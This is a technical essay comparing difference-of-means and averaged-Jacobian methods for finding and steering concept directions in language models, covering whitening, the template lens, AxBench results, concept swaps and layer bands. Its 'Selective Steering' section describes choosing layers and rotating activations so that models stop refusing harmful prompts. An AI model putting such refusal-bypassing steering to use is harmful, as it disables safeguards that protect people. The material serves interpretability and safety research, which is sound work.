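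When gradients vary between contexts, both sides of the lemma have to average over the same text. A lens fitted on general web text and a difference of means computed from stories about spiders average over different distributions, so the lemma doesn't predict that they will match. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two lenses that differ only in the text used to fit them can give different tokens for the same activations.

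Both estimates can also miss an important effect. Suppose the output is the product of two coordinates, each with mean zero. Each coordinate's effect then depends on the sign of the other. If the activations are Gaussian, both sides of the lemma are exactly zero, so estimates from a finite sample would contain only noise.

Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, avoided this kind of cancellation in a model that generates particle collisions. They wanted to change the mass of the Z boson, a particle that can decay into two muons, without disturbing other pairs of muons. They computed the gradient of each pair's mass and looked for a direction in which the squared gradients were large for Z bosons and small for the other pairs. The gradients varied in size by about four orders of magnitude, so they first scaled each gradient to length one to stop a few pairs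 from dominating.

At the chosen layer, the resulting vectors had an average cosine of only 0.15 with the average gradient for Z bosons, because they also had to avoid affecting other pairs. They still changed the logarithm of the mass by 0.126 per unit of steering strength, close to the 0.122 predicted from the gradients. A useful direction can therefore differ from both the average gradient and the difference of means.

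Urquía-Calderón and colleagues also tried a difference of means and a linear classifier, but these changed the generated masses in ways the researchers couldn't interpret physically. The difference of means compared pairs from different particles, while the gradients measured what changes a pair's mass. Because the methods had different targets, this result doesn't show that gradients are the better estimator.

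A similar mismatch arises in language models when the labels don't describe the output that the researcher differentiates. In the derivation above, g is the probability of the label given the activation. If people label prompts as "honest" or "dishonest", the whitened difference of means approximates the gradient of the best possible guess at their labels, but the model may never compute anything like that guess.

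Even "the model writes 'spider' next" doesn't quite match the Jacobian lens, which includes later positions and doesn't differentiate probabilities. With two possible tokens, the gradient of one token's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their scores. This factor is 0.25 in a context where p is 50% and about 0.001 in one where p is 0.1%. An average of probability gradients therefore gives the first context about 250 times as much weight as the second, while an average of score gradients weights them equally.

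### Whitening amplifies noise

The inverse covariance matrix divides each principal direction by its variance, so it enlarges errors most where the activations vary least. Suppose two directions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the groups differ by 1 along the first and not at all along the second. With 50 examples per group, the errors have the following sizes:

- before whitening: 1 ± 0.2 and 0 ± 0.002
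- after whitening: 1 ± 0.2 and 0 ± 20

The second direction contains no signal, but its noise now dominates the estimate.

Researchers also have to estimate Σ. With 200 examples in total and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,897 directions have zero variance in the sample, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even with more than 4,096 examples, the smallest estimated variances can be far too small, which makes their inverses far too large.

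The usual remedy is a ridge term. The researcher adds a small positive number λ to every variance before inverting the matrix:

(Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix. In the example above, λ = 0.01 reduces the noise in the second direction from 20 to 0.2 and changes the signal in the first from 1 to 0.99.

This stability comes at the cost of a systematic error. Compared with exact whitening, the ridge term multiplies the component along a direction with variance s by s/(s + λ). Directions with a variance far above λ hardly change, while those with a variance far below it almost disappear. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of means is (1, 2.4) and the correct answer is (1, 0), but the ridge term gives:

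| λ | Direction | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.07) | 0.997 |
| 1 | (1, 0.57) | 0.87 |
| 10 | (1, 1.81) | 0.48 |
| Very large | (1, 2.4) | 0.38 |

A large λ therefore returns the original difference of means. More examples don't remove this error unless the researcher also reduces λ.

The ridge term does the most harm when the output is sensitive to a direction in which activations barely vary. Ostrow and colleagues prove that directions chosen by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little of the activation variance, so we can't rule this out in advance. Choosing λ by classification accuracy on held-out examples is a sensible way to limit noise, but the best classifier may not match the model's gradient. Reporting the cosine with the averaged gradient for several values of λ is safer than selecting the value that gives the highest agreement.

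### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues use the argument from Stein's lemma to estimate the directions that the Jacobian lens lacks for multi-token words, such as "photosynthesis", without computing gradients. They call the method the template lens, and it works as follows:

1. Choose about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word w, ask Claude to write short passages that lead up to w as the natural next word. The passages stop just before w, never contain it, and vary in topic, framing and style.
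3. Run the model on the passages and average the activations at the final position of each one. This gives an average μ_w(l) for word w at layer l.
4. Subtract the average for the other words, then whiten the result with a ridge term.

The formula is

t_w(l) = (Σₗ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(l) − μ(l))

where μ(l) and Σₗ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the same set of passages. The vector t_w(l) is the linear discriminant direction between contexts in which the model is about to write w and contexts in which it isn't. If the conditions of Stein's lemma held, it would also point along the average gradient of the probability of w.

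Gurnee and colleagues offer the lemma only as motivation for the method. They acknowledge that the activations aren't Gaussian, that the probability of w depends on more than the activation at one position, and that the Jacobian lens differentiates the final activation instead of a probability. The passages also aren't a sample of ordinary text, because Claude wrote them to lead up to particular words. Those words serve as the labels, and they may not be the words the model would write.

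Some practical problems are smaller here than for a typical concept vector. Each word requires a few hundred passages, so the whole vocabulary provides millions of activations for estimating Σₗ. The varied passages should also average out features such as topic, but not features that usually accompany the word. If "photosynthesis" mostly follows textbook-style passages, its template will partly represent that style, unless other words' passages vary enough in style for whitening to remove it.

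The template lens projects an activation onto each t_w, without using the unembedding matrix. A public collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, contains templates for 13,174 words and phrases in Qwen3.6-27B and scores them by their cosine with the activation. Because the activation is the same for every word, this gives the same ranking as dividing each dot product by the template's length. That length depends on the units of the coordinates, so the ranking can change with the units even when the dot products don't.

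Like the tuned lens, a template can use cues that don't influence the output. This probably explains why, in early layers, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest adding causal measurements to the method, which would make it more like the Jacobian lens.

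## Which estimator finds the directions the model uses?

The best estimator depends on the task. A difference of means detects concepts in text about as well as any known method. It also steers a model's writing better than most other vectors computed from activations, though much worse than a plain instruction in the prompt. Directions from an averaged Jacobian do best at changing a reasoning step that the model doesn't write out. The evidence comes mostly from separate experiments, because the main benchmarks for detection and steering don't include an averaged Jacobian.

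### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares a difference of means with other methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It uses two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept, half of which contain the concept.

For detection, each method scored new texts, including some that use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

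To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the models answer ten everyday instructions per concept. They chose the steering strength on five of them and measured success on the other five. An AI judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

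| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
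| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 | – |

The top three methods don't differ significantly at detection. Their scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 without using the model's activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it, so every difference of means in the benchmark may also contain a shared direction for GPT-4o-mini's style. Rare concepts are harder to detect. When only about 1% of the texts had the concept, the F1 score for the difference of means, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.71 at layer 10 of the smaller model.

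Two gradient methods scored below chance. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and used gradients of its output to score individual tokens. An averaged Jacobian uses gradients of the language model's own output, so these results aren't evidence against it.

The difference of means and the linear classifier were almost equal at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Marks and Tegmark found the same with true and false statements. The earlier distinction between patterns and filters may explain both results.

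Training a vector through the model's output gave both the best and the worst steering vectors in the table. The best, ReFT-r1, was also trained to detect the concept and has a fixed length, unlike the worst, which was trained only to steer and has no fixed length. The benchmark doesn't show which of these differences matters more. Even ReFT-r1 was well behind prompting, especially in the larger model.

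### Seven behaviours in a Llama model

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four ways of computing a steering vector from matched pairs. They added each vector at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and measured the average probability of the answer that shows the intended behaviour. Averaged over seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking, the results were:

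- difference of means: 71%
- linear classifier: 56%
- first principal component of the pairs' differences: 53%
- first principal component of the activations: 53%

The difference of means gave the highest probability for every behaviour. It also came first when the vectors were subtracted to produce the opposite behaviour.

Im and Li support this result with a theorem. Let h₊ and h₋ be the activations of a pair with and without the behaviour. The vector v that minimizes the average of

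‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

is the difference of means. This is the standard result that an average minimizes squared error, and it concerns the distance between activations, not the model's output. In the earlier example with a difference of means of (4, 3) and a gradient of (0, 2), the theorem selects (4, 3). Adding (0, 3) would raise the score for "8" by the same amount, 6, with a smaller change to the activation.

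The classifier may also have been at a disadvantage because its vectors were too short. Im and Li give an illustrative example in which the classifier's vector points in nearly the right direction but is much too short. They tried multipliers only up to 3, which may not have been enough to correct the length of some vectors.

### How later results change the picture

Some methods have since scored much higher on AxBench, but the gap between detecting and steering remains. LoRA, which trains a small update to the model's weights, originally scored about 0.64 on Gemma-2-2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model and 0.867 for a trained component called a shift adapter. The paper used the judged steering score to select learning rates, which may account for some of the gain. A low AxBench score can therefore reflect how researchers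 trained a method as well as what the method can do.

The ranking of simple baselines also varies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that its covariance method raised the steering score by an average of 404% across three models, compared with no steering. Principal component analysis was one of the strongest baselines, with a 193% increase, although it had done worse than the difference of means in the original benchmark. The main comparison sets no minimum for fluency or relevance. The covariance method still came first when a minimum was applied, but strict thresholds reduced the scores of the strongest methods most.

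*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor result for sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. It tries 20 steering strengths for each feature and selects the best by the overall rating. Choosing the best of 20 results can exaggerate success unless the final test uses new instructions, as the original benchmark does. Prompting has no steering strength to choose, so it doesn't get the same advantage.

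Gradients did better than a difference of means in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), which steers models towards levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. For the level "Understand", repeated gradient steps on sparse features scored 0.950 on the AxBench measure, against 0.752 for the difference of means. A dense version of the optimization scored 0.907, so most of the improvement didn't depend on sparse features. Both versions recompute the gradient as the activation changes, whereas an averaged Jacobian is fixed, so these results only indirectly support using directions from an averaged Jacobian.

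### Gradients, swaps and nonlinear responses

Fabien, a researcher at the AI-auditing organization SaferAI, made a more direct comparison with an output gradient when he looked for a gender direction in GPT-J. He ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", then replaced the component of one prompt's activation along a candidate direction with the corresponding component from the other prompt. If the direction contains all the gender information that the model uses, the output should change as if the whole prompt had been swapped.

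The gradient that favours "she" over "he" did about as badly as a linear classifier. A method that searches for a direction whose removal prevents linear classification worked much better, as did a method that Fabien trained on the success of the swap. In GPT-2, however, the gradient worked almost as well as the removal method but generalized less well to other sentences.

Nonlinearity could explain the failure in GPT-J. In a linear model with the same gradient everywhere, swapping the component along the gradient would transfer the whole effect. For example, if the difference is (4, 3) and the gradient is (0, 2), the swap changes the activation by (0, 3) and the score by 6. Adding the full difference also changes the score by 6. The poor result suggests that the gradient varied between contexts or positions, or that the response to a full-sized change was far from linear.

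Fabien later became less confident in his trained direction. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, while removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Directions trained on interventions can still be useful. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) notes that a supervised method of this kind did better than sparse autoencoder features in MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues for finding causal variables inside models.

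Another way to test a direction is to rotate an activation gradually towards it and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. Small rotations often have little effect, and the effect rises steeply only beyond a certain angle. Researchers ran this test on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They used differences of means for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female, each computed from thirty matched prompts per group.

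The response began at much smaller angles for these vectors than for random directions or sparse autoencoder features. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts. Activations already vary a lot along such differences, so they are a harder comparison than arbitrary vectors. The result also held when the researchers added vectors without keeping the activation's length fixed and when they measured the change in the model's output probabilities.

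This is good evidence that a difference of means can point in a direction to which the model is unusually sensitive, but it doesn't show which part of the vector causes the response. A vector from English to Mandarin may combine language, script and punctuation, and the model may respond to all three. Gradient methods could miss this sensitivity, because a gradient measures only the slope before any rotation, where the response curve is flat.

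### Splitting a mean-based vector into two parts

The experiments that compare the two estimators most directly split a mean-based vector into a part made of Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then approximated this vector with a positively weighted sum of 16 lens vectors. The sum accounted for a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, meaning its squared length.

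They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they changed its activations to swap the chosen item for one outside its ten most likely answers. They made every change the same size. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the top five.

A second experiment used 90 two-step questions, like the one about the number of legs on a spider. The mean-based vector came from prompts that imply the same intermediate concept through different clues. The lens part used 25 lens vectors and held roughly 10–15% of the variance. A swap succeeded only if the model's top answer became the answer for the new intermediate concept.

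| Vector used for the swap | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the mean-based vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, Gurnee and colleagues kept the concept's lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. This prevented later layers from using the remainder to restore the concept in the lens directions.

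The naming experiment favours the lens by design. The lens direction for "Rugby" is the one along which the model's tendency to say "Rugby" rises fastest on average, so a vector of the same length from another method is unlikely to do better.

The experiment also sets the two parts to equal length, although they contribute unequally to the original vector. If the lens part has 6.5% of the squared length, its length is √0.065 ≈ 0.25 of the whole, while the remainder's is √0.935 ≈ 0.97. Equalizing them therefore enlarges the lens part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the lens part has more effect per unit of length, but not that it would account for 59% of reports at its natural size.

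The 0% result also needs careful interpretation. Near the output, a word's lens direction is almost the same as its row in the unembedding matrix. Holding the coordinate along that direction fixed in the last layers would therefore nearly fix the word's score, so no vector could easily make the model output the word.

Gurnee and colleagues obtained a similar result when they injected a concept into the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The lens part produced reports nearly as often as the pure lens vectors, while the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. But this test also measures what the model says about a concept, so it favours the lens for the same reason.

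### Does the reasoning test avoid this advantage?

The two-step questions are a fairer test because the answer isn't the word that the experimenters swap. The lens direction for "ant" comes from its effect on saying "ant", so it isn't guaranteed to make the model answer "6" when asked about legs. Even so, the lens part succeeded on 61% of the questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. With 90 questions, the margin of error on each percentage is about 10 points, too small to explain the difference.

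The lens direction for an intermediate concept could still contain part of the answer. If "spider" and "8" often occur together, their lens vectors may overlap, and replacing "spider" might also weaken "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so it didn't work only by changing the answer directly.

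The test only partly answers the question, however. Its intermediate concepts have single-token names, and Gurnee and colleagues first confirmed that such concepts appeared in the lens readout. The results therefore apply only to concepts the lens can find. If the model also reasons with concepts that have no single-token name, the test wouldn't reveal it.

The remainder still changed 28% of the answers, and most of this effect disappeared when the lens coordinates were held fixed. The most natural explanation is that later layers convert information in the remainder into lens directions. If so, the remainder is an earlier step in the same computation, and a vector can influence reasoning without being in the form that later layers read.

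Lens swaps also fail on some kinds of reasoning. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used the same pair of lens vectors to replace one concept with another across several questions, such as changing France to China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The new concept's answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none of the 48 about numbers.

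Swaps tended to fail when the original activation had a low cosine similarity with the lens vector for the concept. For small numbers, the model may use a representation outside the lens directions, or it may use directions that the lens estimates badly. The failures alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Information the model uses outside the lens

In the earlier experiment with Spanish passages, the model could continue writing Spanish after the experimenters exchanged the Spanish and French lens directions. A similar experiment with line lengths shows that a model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it broke lines at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Exchanging the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in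 the sixties didn't move the line break.

When they instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". They found this pattern across eleven passages. A method that works for explicit questions about a count may therefore miss the representation that controls line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for the words the model was most likely to write next. Even over the widest range, this barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions or extracting answers from a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. They also removed random directions as a control for general damage to the model. The lens directions are therefore necessary for some kinds of reasoning, but much of the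 model's ordinary processing doesn't depend on the strongest of them.

Instructions produce the opposite dissociation. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts in each category. For every category they compared two measurements:

- the lens score for words that name the imagined property, such as "python"
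- a probe made from the difference of means between real examples with and without the property, with its lens part removed

The instruction typically raised the lens score by several standard deviations but left the probe score within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Real examples of the property moved the probe score by three to six standard deviations but didn't always raise the lens score. For example, a sentence in the past tense moved the probe score by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens ranking.

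This shows that a mean-based probe and a lens can respond to different things, even when both are labelled "Python". A researcher therefore needs one measurement for whether the text is Python and another for whether the model is thinking about Python. The probe learned from real code, so it may detect particular keywords and punctuation, which an instruction to imagine Python can't change. The experimenters also removed the probe's lens part, so it couldn't measure any change in the lens's directions. The result doesn't establish that an ordinary difference of means would ignore the instruction.

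### Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses

Part of the lens's success could come from the unembedding matrix, which the logit and tuned lenses also use. To test what the averaged Jacobian adds, Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, including two-step questions, arithmetic, rhyming poetry, translation between languages and typing errors. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted next token. A lens counted as recovering the concept if the concept ranked among its top k words at any layer, and the overall score combined the results for many values of k.

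The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six tasks. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step questions and word associations, and by a substantial margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing in the poetry and association prompts, where the readout position came just before a line break or a full stop. Its training rewards predicting the next token, so it tends to show that punctuation instead of the concept.

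One question required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but produced meaningless fragments before layer 58, on a scale where 100 is the end of the model. The tuned lens showed the correct answer, "red", from layer 38 onwards, but did not show the intermediate step, "Mars".

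On two-step questions, removing a concept's Jacobian-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing its logit- or tuned-lens direction. KL divergence doesn't distinguish a relevant change from general disruption. Swaps are a more specific test because each has a predicted answer, and Jacobian-lens swaps produced that answer substantially more often in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

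Jacobian-lens swaps on 50 two-step questions succeeded 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The comparison supports averaging Jacobians rather than using the unembedding matrix alone (the logit lens). It doesn't show that the resulting directions are the best possible, and 30% to 46% of the swaps failed, depending on the model. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens very useful in the later layers, where it is simpler and recovers much of the same content.

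Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, and in the earlier GPT-2 reproduction the logit lens did better at predicting words. A commentary on the Claude paper by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the paper's lens finds something significant inside models, but warns against reading too much into explanations devised after seeing the results.

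### The template lens on longer concepts

The template lens uses whitened averages instead of gradients, so it is a more direct test of whether a mean-based estimate can replace the Jacobian lens.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens and the template lens on 126 multi-step questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. A readout succeeded if the concept was among the top ten words. The Jacobian lens worked well for single-token concepts but much less well as the concepts grew longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens performed about equally well at every length.

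For example, on a question involving photosynthesis, the template lens ranked the whole word near the top, while the Jacobian lens showed only "phot". Templates also worked as interventions. When the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian-lens vectors of "tch" and "beeth", the first fragments of the two names, did not produce this change.

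The broader swap test used 53 pairs of single-token concepts and 59 pairs of longer ones. Success with the Jacobian lens fell for the longer concepts, but success with the template lens didn't. For single-token concepts, the two lenses were close:

| Questions | Better at readouts | Better at swaps |
|---|---|---|
| New set with concepts of varying length, single-token concepts only | Jacobian lens, slightly | Template lens, modestly |
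| Original 50 questions | Template lens, modestly | Jacobian lens |

Neither lens has a clear advantage on single tokens, because each does better on one of the two sets. This gives some support to the argument from Stein's lemma, since an estimate based on averages can nearly match one based on gradients. But templates differ from the earlier "Tell me about {concept}" vectors in their examples as well as in whitening. Templates come from positions where the word is the natural continuation, which makes them closer to the output that the Jacobian lens measures. To isolate the effect of whitening, researchers would have to compare whitened and unwhitened vectors from the same passages.

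The template lens also has faults that the Jacobian lens mostly avoids. It jumps to the answer early and is worse at reading the final layer. In a set of chat transcripts, the model's next word was among the top ten templates only 67% of the time, even though the template vocabulary included every word tested.

A small set of irrelevant words also appeared near the top in many transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues removed these words from the vocabulary, which made the readouts easier to use but didn't correct whatever caused the high scores. The same fault could raise the scores of the remaining words, and a wrong readout would be harder to notice if the word were plausible.

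## How are layer bands found, and what can create a false one?

Both estimators give a direction at every layer, so researchers need a rule for deciding which layers represent a concept. With a difference of means, they usually look at how well the direction separates examples, how similar it is at neighbouring layers, or how well it steers the model. Gurnee and colleagues instead used statistics of the Jacobian lens to place their band between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Each procedure can produce a band that is partly an artifact of the procedure.

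### Choosing layers for a difference of means

To measure how well each layer separates two groups of examples, a researcher computes the difference of their means at that layer and projects new examples onto it. The band consists of the layers where the gap between the groups' projections, in standard deviations, exceeds a threshold.

She can also compare the directions of neighbouring layers, where a run of high cosines suggests that the direction is stable. But a layer only adds to the residual stream, so the next layer's difference of means is

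dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + uₗ

where uₗ is the difference of means of whatever layer l adds. If uₗ is small, the cosine is high whatever the layer does. Suppose d starts with length 1, and each of the next ten layers adds a part of length 0.3 that is perpendicular to everything before it. Every pair of neighbours has a cosine of at least 0.96, but the first and last directions have a cosine of only 0.73. Comparing all pairs of layers would reveal this drift.

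In a steering sweep, the researcher adds a vector at one layer at a time and measures the output, as Turner and colleagues did with their "weddings" vector. The result depends on whether she uses each layer's own vector or the same one throughout, and on how she scales the vector. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream, so its effect may come from a component at layer 25 that uses it.

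### The rule in Selective Steering

*Selective Steering* uses separation to decide where to steer. It applies the following steps to refusal, with 416 harmful and 416 harmless prompts:

1. Compute a difference of means at every layer.
2. Choose the one with the highest average cosine with the others as a single global direction.
3. Project each group's average activation at every layer onto this direction.
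4. Steer only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two groups' projections were near zero in the early layers, had opposite signs in the middle layers, and became less separated towards the end. The rule applies to each layer separately, so the selected layers don't have to be consecutive.

Whether two projections have opposite signs depends on their midpoint as well as the gap between them. If the midpoint is m and the gap is s, the projections are m + s/2 and m − s/2, which have opposite signs only if s is more than twice the size of m. Projections of +0.01 and −0.01 therefore pass with a gap of only 0.02, while 5 and 3 fail with a gap of 2. As a result, a large constant component along the global direction can exclude a layer that separates the prompts well.

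The choice of global direction also affects which layers pass the test. A long run of similar layers has many high cosines, so step 2 tends to pick a direction from that run. If another layer's own direction is perpendicular to the global one, that layer would have no gap along the global direction and would fail the test, even if its own direction separated the prompts perfectly.

At the selected layers, Selective Steering rotates activations within a plane that contains the global direction. The paper compares methods on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by how often steering overcomes refusal. Its headline 5.5-fold improvement is over an older rotation method on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On that model, the improvement over an adaptive version of the older method was 1.9-fold, and Selective Steering tied with the adaptive version on the main measure in two of the eight models. Selective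 Steering preserved other abilities much better than the older method. On 100 school maths problems, the older method reduced Qwen2.5-3B's score from 88% to zero, while Selective Steering left it at 88%.

These comparisons change both the layers and the rotation formula, so the main results don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing layers. *Selective Steering* reports that both changes are essential. It argues that the older formula fails because it changes the activation's length, but the formula as printed preserves the length. For example, if the part of an activation in the plane is (3, 4), rotating it to an angle of 0 gives (5, 0), which also has length 5. The formulas differ in that the older one moves every activation to the same angle, which erases differences between prompts, while the new one turns every activation by the same amount.

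### The same concept at different layers

Nicolson and colleagues, cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, found in their work on concept activation vectors that the same concept gives different directions at different layers. The relation between the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark studied in LLaMA-2-13B also changed with depth.

A concept can still be present in a later layer after its direction has changed. Suppose the model stores a concept along (1, 0) at layer 10 and along (0, 1) at layer 20. Each layer's own vector separates the examples perfectly, but the vector from layer 10 doesn't separate them at all at layer 20. A researcher should therefore say whether a band was found with one fixed direction or with a separate direction for each layer.

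Likewise, a sensitivity score of the kind Kim and colleagues use may be positive at one layer but not at another.

### How the lens gives a band from 38 to 92

Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100 so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. The sampled layers are about 4.2 points apart. Fourteen of them fall in the band, nine come before it and two after it. Six measures change near its edges:

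| Measure | Before layer 38 | Layers 38–92 | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of lens geometry | One block | One long block | One small block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Peakedness of readouts | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence across positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Effective dimension | Low | High | Rises again |
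| Active lens vectors | Near zero | About 25 | Outside the reported plateau |

**Similarity of lens geometry.** At each layer, the first measure computes the similarity between the lens vectors of every pair of tokens, such as "spider" and "ant". It then compares the matrices of different layers using a score called centered kernel alignment. Rotating all the vectors in a layer together doesn't change their similarities, so two layers can have the same geometry even if "spider" points in a different direction in each. The measure groups layers into blocks but doesn't show what each block does. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the middle block holds the abstract content, because the first layer contains little more than the current token and the last must encode the next one.

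**Next-token accuracy** is the share of positions where the model's top prediction is among the lens's highest-ranked tokens. It rises steeply in the final layers, and Gurnee and colleagues interpret this rise as the point where lens vectors mainly drive the next word and no longer serve as intermediate results.

Excess kurtosis measures peakedness, or how far a few scores stand out from the rest, and it is zero for a normal distribution. For example, if 9,990 tokens have normally distributed scores and another ten score ten standard deviations above that group's average, the excess kurtosis is about 8. A peaked readout can still be meaningless, because the highest-scoring tokens may all be commas and spaces, as with the modified GPT-2 lens described earlier.

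**Persistence** is how often the top lens token at one position is also the top token a few positions later, compared with the same readouts in shuffled order. Shuffling accounts for tokens that are common everywhere. High persistence suggests content such as a topic, which stays relevant over several words.

However, Ostrow and colleagues argue that the lens's bias toward coherent effects explains earlier results with it, so some of the persistence may reflect what the lens can detect. The band could even be just the layers whose effects are consistent enough to remain after averaging, and other layers could have abstract content with less consistent effects. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether coherent directions form a global workspace.

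**Effective dimension** is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the lens vectors. A low value means the vectors for different tokens point along only a few independent directions.

To count active lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation with a sum of K lens vectors. They increase K until the next lens vector improves the approximation by less than a vector from a random set of the same size. The median count in the band is about 25, but this isn't the number of separate concepts, because several vectors can represent one concept. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them appeared in the lens across the band's layers combined, but only one or two at a single layer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that different layers can hold different concepts.

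All six measures depend on the same averaged Jacobians, so their agreement doesn't count as six independent confirmations. If the averaged Jacobian is wrong at some layer, all six can be wrong there.

### What can create a false band

The last layers must look different in any model. At the layer the lens targets, the lens vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix, so next-token accuracy must rise towards the end even if the model has no special band before the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled definition separating intermediate content from output. The next token also sometimes appears in the lens within the band.

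Steering sweeps have the same problem if they score the word the researcher is steering towards. Adding the unembedding row for "8" just before the output raises the score of "8" in any model, so success there is not evidence of an "8" concept in earlier layers.

Activation lengths also change with depth. *Selective Steering* found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they grow quickly in early layers, level off in the middle, and rise steeply near the output. If the typical length is 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, a steering vector of length 5 is half as long as the early activation but only 5% as long as the late one, so steering may appear to work only in early layers. If the activations grow tenfold but are otherwise unchanged, the raw gap between the groups also grows tenfold, and the concept appears strongest in late layers. Scaling the steering vector to the typical activation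 length at each layer, and dividing the gap by the standard deviation within each group, would remove both effects.

The threshold can determine the width of a band. Suppose a direction's AUROC at seven consecutive layers is 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.81, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.64. A threshold of 0.75 gives a band of three layers, 0.70 gives five, and 0.60 gives all seven. A researcher who sees the curve first can pick a threshold that makes the band match one found by another method. She should set the threshold in advance or report the whole curve.

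Sampling only some layers makes gradual changes look abrupt. If a measure rises steadily over four layers, a researcher who samples every fourth layer may see it jump from its lowest to its highest value in one step. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling exaggerates the sharpness of the boundaries, and that in some models the change is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks.

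One of their own comparisons shows a gradual change even with this sampling. The average cosine between a token's Jacobian-lens and logit-lens vectors rises from near zero at layer 38 to about 0.7 at layer 58, so the geometry of the lens is still changing well inside the band.

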